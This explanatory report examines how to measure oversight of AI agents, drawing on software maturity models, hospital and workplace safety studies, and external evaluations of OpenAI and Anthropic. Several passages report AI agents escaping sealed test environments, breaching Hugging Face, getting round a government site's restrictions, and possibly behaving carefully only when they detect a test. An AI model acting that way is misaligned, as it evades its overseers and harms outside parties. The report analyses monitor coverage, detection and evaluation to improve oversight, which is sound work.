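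Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety work before its latest transfer, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which the model may not help with research to make future models more capable. An auditor could easily check that Anthropic waited, but the wait is useful only if people examine the model in the meantime.

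Anthropic says it has repaired more than 18,000 security flaws. That figure measures work done, and it could reflect a thorough search, a system with many flaws, or both. It would be more informative if reported with the number of serious flaws still open and the rate at which new ones appear.

### Measuring whether oversight is getting better

The most basic measure is the share of agent activity that a person or an automated system reviews. Business Today reports that OpenAI now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex, its coding agent. This share leaves out agents that the company doesn't know it is running, which is the insurer's shadow-agent problem. OpenAI says it looks for these by continually checking for models started outside Control Room.

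Full coverage is also of little use if the reviewers can't understand what they see. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. The company therefore tests how reliably its monitors spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Publishing those results next to the coverage figure would make both more useful.

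Detection times are hard to compare across incidents. When OpenAI replayed July's recorded activity through its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In September's live incident, it came within 15 minutes. The agents behaved differently and only the September alert was live, so these times don't show that monitoring became twice as fast. Average detection times also leave out incidents that nobody has detected yet. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Outsiders learn more when a company lists who discovered each incident, and when, than when it reports an average.

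The time to stop in September, two and a half hours, isn't fairly comparable with the 35 seconds reported now. The September figure includes the time people spent deciding, while the 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the order. If staff are as confused next time as they were in September, there will still be a long delay before Control Room receives the order. OpenAI could get a fair measure by staging unannounced drills and timing them from the alert to the stop.

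Repeat failures may be the best test of whether a company has changed its process, though the result depends on what counts as a repeat. The September escape wasn't one if the term means an agent using the same gap twice, but if it means an agent reaching the outside world from an environment that should have been sealed, OpenAI had two between July and September. Companies should decide what counts as a repeat before the next incident, because a company that wants to look good will prefer the narrow definition.

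Raw incident counts are a poor measure because they rise when monitoring improves. On 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI began publishing cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, starting with six from the previous six months. A case can qualify without having caused harm. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes OpenAI's caution that the six don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Calculating a rate from either number would require a stable definition of an incident and the amount of agent activity behind the count.

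### What one replay can prove

The replay of July's activity tested only whether the new monitoring would have flagged that attack. It would have done so more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That margin is encouraging because even if staff had then taken as long to stop the agents as they did in September, they would have finished more than a day before the breach.

But OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded its monitoring. To show that it works more generally, the monitoring would have to catch escapes that its designers had not seen. A monitor that misses a fraction *m* of such escapes has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching *n* independent ones in a row. At 95% confidence, one catch therefore rules out only miss rates above 95%. Ten in a row would rule out rates above about 26%, and it takes 59 to rule out rates above 5%. These figures apply to real use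 only if the trials resemble the escapes that real agents will attempt.

The rate of false alerts matters too, because a monitor that flagged everything would also pass the replay. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work in August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies*. If each agent set off one false alert a year, staff would face about 82 a day, which would take 41 hours to clear at half an hour each. Staff with that workload may start to wave alerts through, as the insurer's approvers did with large payments.

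Outside evaluators could settle some of this. OpenAI has agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and internal systems. METR will assess both alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which comes close to covering what the replay can't show. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems, so a good result for one model may not hold for the next.

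Developers that pause also lose ground to rivals that carry on. On 30 November, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. For that to work, every company would have to define "reliably" the same way, and none of the figures OpenAI has published so far could serve as the common measure.

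## Do organisations with higher maturity levels get better results?

Software organisations with higher maturity levels probably do get better results. The most careful research followed one development organisation as it rose from level 1 to level 5, and severe defects fell as a share of all defects. But nobody has cleanly separated the effect of a higher level from the other traits of a well-run organisation, and research on hospitals and workplace injuries has the same problem. The maturity models for AI agents discussed so far rest on simulations and expert judgement, and none has had a field test of this kind.

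### One developer over twenty years

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 software products from a major IT firm, using the five-level Capability Maturity Model. Higher maturity went with better quality but took more development effort. The better quality then saved enough time and effort to outweigh the extra work, so the more mature projects finished sooner and needed less effort overall.

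*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier paper by the same team, reports the size of the savings. A 1% increase in quality was associated with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort. If that relationship held over a larger range, doubling quality would cut development time by about 27% (1 − 2^−0.45) and effort by about 34%, before counting the extra time and effort the more rigorous process requires. Each round of improvement raised quality by less than the one before, so the early rounds probably brought the largest benefits.

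A firm can reduce its defects overall without reducing the serious ones as much. During a nine-year improvement programme at Hewlett-Packard, overall defect density fell sixfold, but critical and serious defects fell only by a factor of 2.5. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, describe this case and test whether the same thing happened elsewhere. They used records of 7,545 defects in a 7.7-million-line inventory management system, which one company developed for one customer over twenty years while rising from maturity level 1 to level 5.

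A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or broke a function the business depended on. The estimates allow for the project's size, its complexity and how clearly the customer had stated its requirements. For an average project, one extra maturity level lowered the chance that a defect was severe by about 2.7 percentage points among defects found during development, and by about 14 points among those users found after the system went live. The second drop is large, given that 61% of the defects users found were severe.

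The benefit depended heavily on the project. The estimated share of development defects that were severe changed as follows:

| Kind of project | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 61.3% | 60.2% |
| High complexity | 65.8% | 45.4% |
| Large | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| Clear requirements | 64.0% | 46.6% |

Small projects and those with unclear requirements gained little. A disciplined process can help people build what the customer asked for, but when the requirements are unclear, they still have to work out what the customer meant.

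The data are unusually good, because assessors from outside the site rated the levels, and the developer and the customer checked each other's defect records. But all 7,545 defects came from one organisation whose level changed only a handful of times, so the study is smaller than the defect count suggests, and anything else that changed in those years could explain part of the result. Harter and colleagues checked team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of releases, and found no significant effect from any of them. The company also slipped from level 3 to level 2 for a year, which makes a steady trend over time a less likely explanation. Other changes, such as better testing tools, could still have contributed.

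The outcome was also the share of defects that were severe, rather than their number. Suppose a software team has 60 severe defects and 40 minor ones, then starts recording 80 more minor ones that it used to ignore. The severe share drops from 60% to 33%, although the software is no safer. Earlier work by the same researchers found that defects as a whole became rarer, which makes this less worrying.

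Most of the best evidence seems to come from one well-documented division, so these three papers are probably not three independent tests. Two of them describe the systems integration division of a large IT company working on inventory or materials software, and the 2000 paper has the same authors and the same number of products as the 1998 paper.

### Success stories from the scale's creator

The Software Engineering Institute, which created the model, collected evidence from many more organisations. It had a harder time finding any that had failed.

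Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994), in *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, asked 20 early adopters for data and could use data from 13. Some of the others couldn't release their figures or hadn't tied their measurements closely to the model. Among the 13, the median productivity gain was 35% a year, defects reported after release fell by a median of 39% a year, and the median return was five dollars for each dollar spent on improvement.

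The productivity figure is based on four organisations, with gains of 9%, 12%, 58% and 67%. The 67% gain comes mainly from a comparison of two projects. The 58% gain counts code that the organisation reused from earlier work. Without that code, the gain would be 28% and the median would fall from 35% to 20%. The return on investment is based on five organisations, and the costs generally left out the time that ordinary staff spent putting new procedures in place.

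Herbsleb and colleagues themselves called their sample "opportunistic", said every participant had had a good experience, and advised readers to treat the results as a sign of what was possible in a supportive environment.

Twelve years later, Gibson, Goldenson and Kost (2006), in *Performance Results of CMMI-Based Process Improvement*, gathered results from 35 organisations that used the model's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). Thirty of them had results that could be expressed as a change over time:

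| Result | Median improvement | Range | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 34% | 3% to 87% | 29 |
| Schedule | 50% | 2% to 95% | 22 |
| Productivity | 61% | 11% to 329% | 20 |
| Quality | 48% | 2% to 132% | 34 |
| Customer satisfaction | 14% | −4% to 55% | 7 |
| Return on investment | 4.0 to 1 | 1.7 to 27.7 to 1 | 22 |

Only one of these 134 data points, the −4%, shows a result getting worse. Changing how an organisation works is difficult, so a fair sample would include more such results. Most of the data came from conference talks and papers by people at the organisations concerned, which were mainly at levels 4 and 5, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that firms rarely discuss their disappointments in public.

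They also argue that such consistent results are very unlikely to arise by chance alone. That is true, but selective publication can produce consistent results even if the model has no effect. Suppose 200 firms adopt a maturity model that does nothing. Their defect rates still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. About 100 firms will see an improvement, and if only those firms publish, the median published improvement will be about 20%. With more variation, the median would be higher. Without knowing how many firms tried the model and gave up, nobody can work out how much of the 48% in the table would remain if those firms were included.

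More recent figures from the scale's owners have a similar weakness. According to ISACA's *CMMI Performance Report Vol. 2* (2022), appraised organisations had an 81.3% success rate on the objectives they targeted. This figure doesn't show how often similar organisations meet their objectives without CMMI, or how ambitious the objectives were. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report Performance Results 2026* (2026) also draws on appraisal results, which leave out any firm that abandoned its programme before an appraisal.

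Surveys reach a broader group, but they often ask the same people about both the process and its results. A manager who has spent two years getting a department to level 3 has a strong motive to believe that its work has improved. *After the Appraisal*, for example, covers a wide range of software organisations and concludes that maturity leads to better quality and more reliable schedules. It also reports that the vast majority of respondents found their appraisals accurate and useful.

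The institute's researchers also knew about this problem. In *Use & Organizational Impact of Process Performance Modeling in CMMI High Maturity Organizations*, a presentation on a later survey, Goldenson, McCurley and Stoddard (2009) warned that perceptions probably differ by maturity level and that they had measured an association at one point in time. They added that cause and effect often run in both directions. For example, a firm that delivers on time has staff to spare for improving its process.

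Some studies include no projects at lower maturity levels for comparison. Agrawal and Chari analysed 37 projects in four organisations and concluded that high maturity weakens the effects of most factors once thought to drive effort, quality and development time. But every project was at level 5, so they could compare their results only with earlier findings from elsewhere. Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012) wrote in *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density* that there were still few empirical studies supporting the common assumption that a more structured process gives a better product.

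### Hospitals with better electronic records

Snowdon, Hussein and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger sample, of 1,026 US hospitals, in *Digital Maturity as a Predictor of Quality and Safety Outcomes*. They used the Electronic Medical Record Adoption Model (EMRAM), which rates a hospital's use of electronic records in stages from 0 to 7. They compared the hospitals' stages with their safety grades and scores from the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that rates hospitals, and adjusted for each hospital's size, location, ownership, teaching status and role as a referral centre.

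Hospitals at stages 6 and 7 had better safety results than those at stage 0. MobiHealthNews' *How digital maturity affects patient outcomes* (2024) calls this a "direct link", but the study's design cannot support that claim because the researchers only observed each hospital's stage and safety record. A rich, well-managed hospital can afford both a good records system and enough nurses, and statistical controls would only partly account for that. Digital Health's *HIMSS study suggests digitally mature hospitals perform better on safety* (2023), which covered the early findings, more cautiously reported a correlation.

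HIMSS, a health technology association, has a stake in the study's result. Its analytics arm developed EMRAM, and the study's lead author, Anne Snowdon, is HIMSS's chief scientific research officer. Healthcare Finance News, which HIMSS owns, points out that the safety measures came from Leapfrog, an organisation not associated with HIMSS. This is a real strength, because the owner of the scale did not grade the outcomes. However, one of the paper's authors works at Leapfrog. If Leapfrog's scores give credit for electronic systems that also earn a hospital a higher stage, part of the link between stage and safety score would come from that overlap.

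EMRAM also doesn't measure how rigorous oversight is, because a hospital moves up the scale mainly by adopting more capable record systems. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be a scale on which firms score higher for deploying more advanced agents. If the top-scoring firms had good safety records, the reason could be that rich firms buy better technology.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

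Industrial safety resembles agent oversight more closely, since serious accidents are rare and managers need to prevent them before there are enough to count. Many companies use maturity scales to rate their "safety culture", meaning their shared habits and attitudes towards danger. Filho and Waterson (2018) reviewed this research in *Maturity models and safety culture* and found that most studies use the scales to describe a company, while few test whether the ratings are reliable or valid. So after years of use, there was still little evidence that companies with higher safety-culture levels had fewer accidents.

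Research on certified management systems has gone further. OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. It had a single certificate instead of levels, which a site earned by having certain processes and procedures in place, much as it would earn a maturity level. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested whether certified sites were safer.

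Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that sites that chose certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than sites that didn't. After certification, the certified sites had 20% fewer cases than similar uncertified sites over the same period.

Some invented figures show why it matters to keep these apart. Suppose uncertified sites average 5 injuries a year for every 100 workers, while sites about to seek certification average 4. A further 20% drop brings the certified sites to 3.2. A simple comparison would make the certificate appear to reduce injuries by 36% (from 5 to 3.2), although more than half of the gap was there before anyone applied.

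Matching similar sites accounts only for differences that researchers can see. It can't rule out that a site applied for the certificate because a new manager cared about safety, and that this manager would have reduced injuries without it. BSI, which sells certification, therefore overstates the result when it says the research on roughly 300 certified establishments "conclusively" proved the benefit. The 20% figure is still good evidence, and better than anything the software success stories offer.

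Other studies of the same standard have found mixed results. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profits at 211 US-listed manufacturers all improved more after certification than would otherwise have been expected. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only weakly associated with lower accident rates. In a comparison of six Iranian companies, safety improved after certification at one of the three certified companies, and certified years did not have significantly fewer injuries overall.

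Among the Spanish firms, certification was more common in industries with worse accident records, perhaps because those industries had more to gain from it. Selection can therefore make certification look less effective than it is, and not only more effective, as happens when better-run firms are the first to apply. A researcher can't correct for this without knowing which firms applied and why.

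### Does the order of the levels matter?

The research above barely tests the claim that practices work best in a particular order. The hospital study compared the top two stages with the bottom one, so it can't show whether moving from stage 3 to stage 4 helps. The study of defect severity treated the maturity level as a number and estimated the same effect for every one-level increase. Neither study compared organisations that followed the order with organisations that didn't.

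One of the institute's own success stories suggests that organisations need not adopt practices in the strict order of the levels. Bull HN, a computer company, began inspecting its designs and code in April 1990 at its site in Phoenix. Peer review belongs to level 3, but an assessment that September placed the site at level 1. Herbsleb and colleagues report that the inspections succeeded anyway. The site estimated that it saved at least $1.2 million a year from inspecting requirements and designs, and $2.3 million from inspecting code. The results persuaded managers to support other changes, and about two years later the site reached level 2.

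The savings depend on the company's own assumptions about what late defects cost, and the evidence comes from one site. Still, the case suggests that a single well-chosen practice can produce much of the improvement that people credit to a maturity level, and can even save enough to cover the cost of moving up the levels. A firm's level may be a fairly good sign that it has useful practices without being the reason it does well.

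### A study that could settle it

Researchers would need a randomised trial to separate the effect of better oversight from the effect of being a better-run firm. They could recruit several hundred firms that run AI agents and want to raise their oversight level, and have independent assessors rate them all. Half the firms, chosen at random, would get help to move up a level now, and the other half would get it a year later. Both groups would then include well-run firms. The researchers would keep counting failures at firms that dropped out, so that failed programmes stayed in the results.

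Errors have to be counted independently of the firms' own logs. Suppose agents at a firm with poor oversight make 100 wrong payments and the staff notice 10, while agents at a firm with good oversight make 40 and the staff notice 36. The better firm would look more than three times worse in the incident logs. Outside auditors would get the comparison right if they examined a random sample of closed cases at both firms without knowing which group either belonged to.

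A second lottery could test whether the order in which firms adopt practices matters. Some firms would start with spending limits and an off switch, and others with logging and monitoring. If the order made no difference to the number of wrong payments, firms could choose whichever order suited them.

Such a trial is feasible for wrong refunds, but serious failures are too rare to study this way. Suppose a firm with ordinary oversight has one serious agent failure every 20 years, and better oversight halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 46 failures in the comparison group, which means following around 900 firms in each group for a year. If better oversight cut failures by only 20%, the figure reported for workplace injuries, they would need about 7,000 firms in each group. These are minimums because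 they assume that all firms face the same risk and that failures are independent, whereas a fault in one popular AI model could affect hundreds of firms at once.

Researchers could use a smaller sample if they counted events that happen more often than disasters, such as near misses, or planted harmless errors and recorded how many each firm caught. They would still have to find out whether firms that do well on these measures also have fewer disasters.

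### What carries over to AI agents

The software evidence applies best to failures that resemble software defects: frequent errors that people can count and trace to a cause. A retailer that handles thousands of refunds a week has many of these. It can reasonably expect written limits, regular checks and measurement to reduce its ordinary wrong refunds, and it can see within a few months whether they have.

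An organisation should be more careful about assuming that its worst failures will decline at the same rate as the rest, because at Hewlett-Packard they didn't. An agent may misread return dates for one reason and delete the customer database for an unrelated one, so a practice that catches the first error may not prevent the second.

Two findings suggest that good process might matter more for agents than for simpler software. Higher maturity levels helped the developer most on its large and complex projects. Lo and colleagues found that manufacturers gained more from safety certification when their operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that trouble at one step spread quickly to the next. A group of claims agents that share a memory and hand work to each other fits that description. But these findings come from software development and manufacturing, so they apply to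 agents only by analogy. The developer also gained little where requirements were unclear, and firms often give agents loose instructions such as "flag suspicious claims". If an insurer's own staff disagree about what counts as suspicious, settling that question will probably do more good than reaching another maturity level.

The speed at which AI agents change is a bigger obstacle. The developer worked on one system in one programming language for twenty years, so its process had time to mature around a stable product. Moving up one level is likely to take a firm a year or two, and it may replace the model inside its agents several times in that period. By the time researchers published a careful trial, the agents they had studied might no longer be in use. Evidence should stay useful for longer when a practice doesn't depend on the model, such as a cap enforced by the payment system, than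 when it does, such as an alarm tuned to one model's normal behaviour.

Unlike software defects, agents may also respond to being checked, as people do. When Bull HN started inspecting its bug fixes, only about 13% of the inspections found anything wrong, yet the number of faulty fixes fell by half. Herbsleb and colleagues thought the programmers might have taken more care because they knew someone would look. That was good for customers because the inspections covered the real work.

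An agent that can tell a test from real work might be careful only during the test. A firm that moved up a level by testing more often would then get better test results while its agents kept making the same mistakes with customers. To find out whether a higher level has helped, researchers and firms therefore need outcomes from live operation, such as the share of last month's payments that an auditor finds should not have been made.

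## Can an organisation's rating of itself be trusted?

An organisation can find its weak spots by rating itself, but the rating is poor evidence for anyone else because whoever assigns it usually gains from a high one. Auditors have caught Australian government agencies overstating their security. American chemical companies in a scheme that had them grade their own environmental practices improved more slowly than companies outside it. AI developers now let outsiders check some of their claims. These checks have exposed mistakes, but the developers still largely decide what the outsiders can see and publish, and how to respond to a bad finding.

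### Chasing the level

The Capability Maturity Model had critics early on. Bollinger and McGowan (1991) argued in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* that yes-or-no questions were too crude a basis for choosing defence contractors. With a contract at stake, a bidder also has good reason to prepare for the questions instead of improving its software.

James Bach (1994), who worked in commercial software, went further in *The Immaturity of CMM*, arguing that the model pushes companies to pursue a higher level instead of better software. He also thought that it gave procedures too much importance, neglected the skilled people who follow them, and could not explain why some innovative companies did well with little formal process.

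The insurer could easily end up aiming for a higher level rather than better oversight. If its managers tell every team to reach level 3 by December, approvers may start ticking a box for each payment without reading the claim. The records will then show that a named person approved every payment, and an assessor who relies on them will raise the rating even though the insurer pays the wrong people as often as before.

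Humphrey and his colleague Bill Curtis replied to Bollinger and McGowan that the questionnaire was only a starting point and that a trained team had to check the answers. According to the 1993 version of the model, a successful project also needs things the model leaves out, such as hiring and keeping good people. Curtis later helped write a companion model on managing staff.

This answers the complaint about the questionnaire better than it answers Bach's complaint about motives. A trained team can spot records written the week before its visit, but it will have more trouble with a company that faithfully follows a useless procedure. Companies will also keep pursuing higher levels as long as those levels help them win contracts.

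### Australian agencies under audit

Australian government agencies report how well they have implemented the Essential Eight, the Australian Signals Directorate's basic defences against hackers. In *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2021), the Australian National Audit Office checked some of these reports. Three of the agencies it examined had claimed full implementation of at least one of the four defences then compulsory, and two of the three were wrong.

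Three agencies are too few to show how often agencies overstate their security. But their claims were about specific technical controls, and such claims leave less room for opinion than a claim to have mature oversight. US defence contractors have also made similar errors when scoring themselves.

Self-ratings can also be unflattering. According to the directorate's *Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024*, only 15% of agencies reported reaching level 2 across all eight defences, down from 25% in 2023. Most agencies admitted to falling short of a level the government expected. Security didn't necessarily get worse, because the directorate had made the levels harder to reach in November 2023. But the agencies supplied the figures themselves, so the true share may be below 15%.

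### A badge without sanctions

The chemical industry tried self-rating after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main US trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety practices, and members reported their own progress in adopting them. For years, the programme didn't require outside checks of these reports and had no real sanctions for members that did badly.

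*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) judged the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme by the toxic emissions of members and non-members, instead of by the practices members said they had adopted. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to opportunism, since a company with a poor record can benefit from the programme's reputation while others do the work. A badge for agent oversight could attract firms with poor records for the same reason.

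The association later required outside certification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% in the years before certification. In a separate study, they found that membership substantially reduced accidents. Pollution and accidents are different outcomes, so comparing the two results can't show how much certification helped. Certifiers also mainly check whether a company has a management system, and a company can have one and still pollute.

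### What "one in five" means

Articles often claim that about a fifth of firms have mature governance for AI agents. The usual source is a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) reports that the survey covered 3,235 respondents in 24 countries, and that about 75% of organisations planned to deploy agents within two years.

For a random sample of that size, a result of 20% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. It is less certain what respondents meant by "mature", because they were judging their own companies. A manager who has never searched for shadow agents may believe that the company has none. The figure is best read as the share of firms whose managers are satisfied with how they govern agents, and the share with good oversight could be much smaller.

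Survey answers can be unstable even on simpler questions, such as whether a firm is deploying agents. Vishnyakova also cites KPMG's quarterly survey of 130 US executives, in which the share of firms deploying agents rose from 11% to 42% during 2025 and then fell to 26%. The explanation offered is that firms moved from pilots to more serious systems. If so, part of the swing may reflect a change in what executives counted as deployment.

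### Grading developers from public documents

AI developers attract more scrutiny than ordinary firms. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers for the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

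The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains. Reviewers graded the domains they knew and gave each indicator whatever weight they thought right. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. These are the overall results and three of the six domain grades:

| Developer | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
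|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The overall grade has the same flaw as the insurer's average. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helped offset its D+ for existential safety. The existential safety domain includes the indicator closest to agent oversight, which is whether a developer monitors and controls its models when its own staff use them. But the domain also covers research and long-term strategy, so even its grade is a poor measure of oversight alone.

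Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its fall from a C+ in the previous edition may reflect very little change.

A bigger limitation is that the reviewers relied on what companies disclosed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also has difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that publishes little. AgentStripes would discount much of this evidence because it gives documentation half the credit of an independent test.

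The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad set of evaluations. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from one of those OpenAI ran. Public documents could show which tests OpenAI ran, but not how well it had sealed the test environments. The index did advise OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff used its models widely.

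The institute, rather than the developers, selected the reviewers, partly for having no conflicts of interest. Some reviewers lead groups that campaign on AI risks, which could make them strict. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

A developer that gets a bad grade is given recommendations and suffers some embarrassment, but it can also stop cooperating. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in this edition and didn't return the survey for the first time since the first edition.

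SaferAI, a French non-profit, looks more narrowly at the safety frameworks that developers publish. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it scored each framework in 2025 on 65 criteria, from 0% if the document didn't mention a practice to 100% for exemplary measures. Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta nine months earlier. Meta may have improved its practice, its document or both. DeepMind objected that the scores didn't reflect all of its safety work.

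The two ratings aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its reviewers did the scoring. If SaferAI missed something in a framework, both ratings could be wrong in the same way.

### What METR found in Anthropic's self-assessments

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has seen much more of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic concluded in its February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how that survey could have made the model look less capable than it was.

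The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded no concern.

Five employees at first gave a different answer, so Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though METR received only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the alarming answers can correct people who were too worried but not those who were too relaxed.

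METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated any important field during months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also warned that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and recommended larger samples, neutral wording and more detailed answer options. But no release depended on the review. Anthropic had launched the model long before METR finished, and the review didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable successor.

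The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to redact the text or veto its publication, but it did neither. It had the same powers over a later review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic made no redactions there either. That is to its credit, but readers can't tell whether it would have allowed a much harsher review to be published.

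### Mistakes that nobody inside had noticed

A company can also rate itself too highly in good faith because it doesn't know that a control has failed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic changed its earlier rating for one category of chemical and biological risk to a worse one after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

Preparing material for an outsider can expose such mistakes. Anthropic found the three break-ins it reported in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in there, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million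 of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had to hand over a complete set, before METR had found anything wrong. The wider search is reassuring, though it relied on Claude to review the conduct of Claude models.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer, but it raised a concern close to Bach's. According to thezvi, it questioned whether a developer that knows what it will measure may end up managing the measurement. thezvi also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

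### Deeper access, with redactions

METR's next investigation went much further. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR is funded by donations and charges no fee, but developers give it access to models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

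METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Six weeks before, Anthropic had estimated its own speedup at 1.5 times or more, which is compatible with METR's estimate.

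The two differed more on what the speedup meant for Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing her colleagues' study, said that in her own reading Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

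Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions about risk at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main judgements on risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR described the important redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, but Anthropic also benefits from the secrecy, and outsiders can't tell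 how many of the redactions the argument covers. McCandlish also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood on the threshold, so the company still judges whether its own policy applies.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI soon made a similar commitment.

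Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. This concern is sensible because Accenture could lose more from a damaged partnership than it earns from the evaluation. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work.

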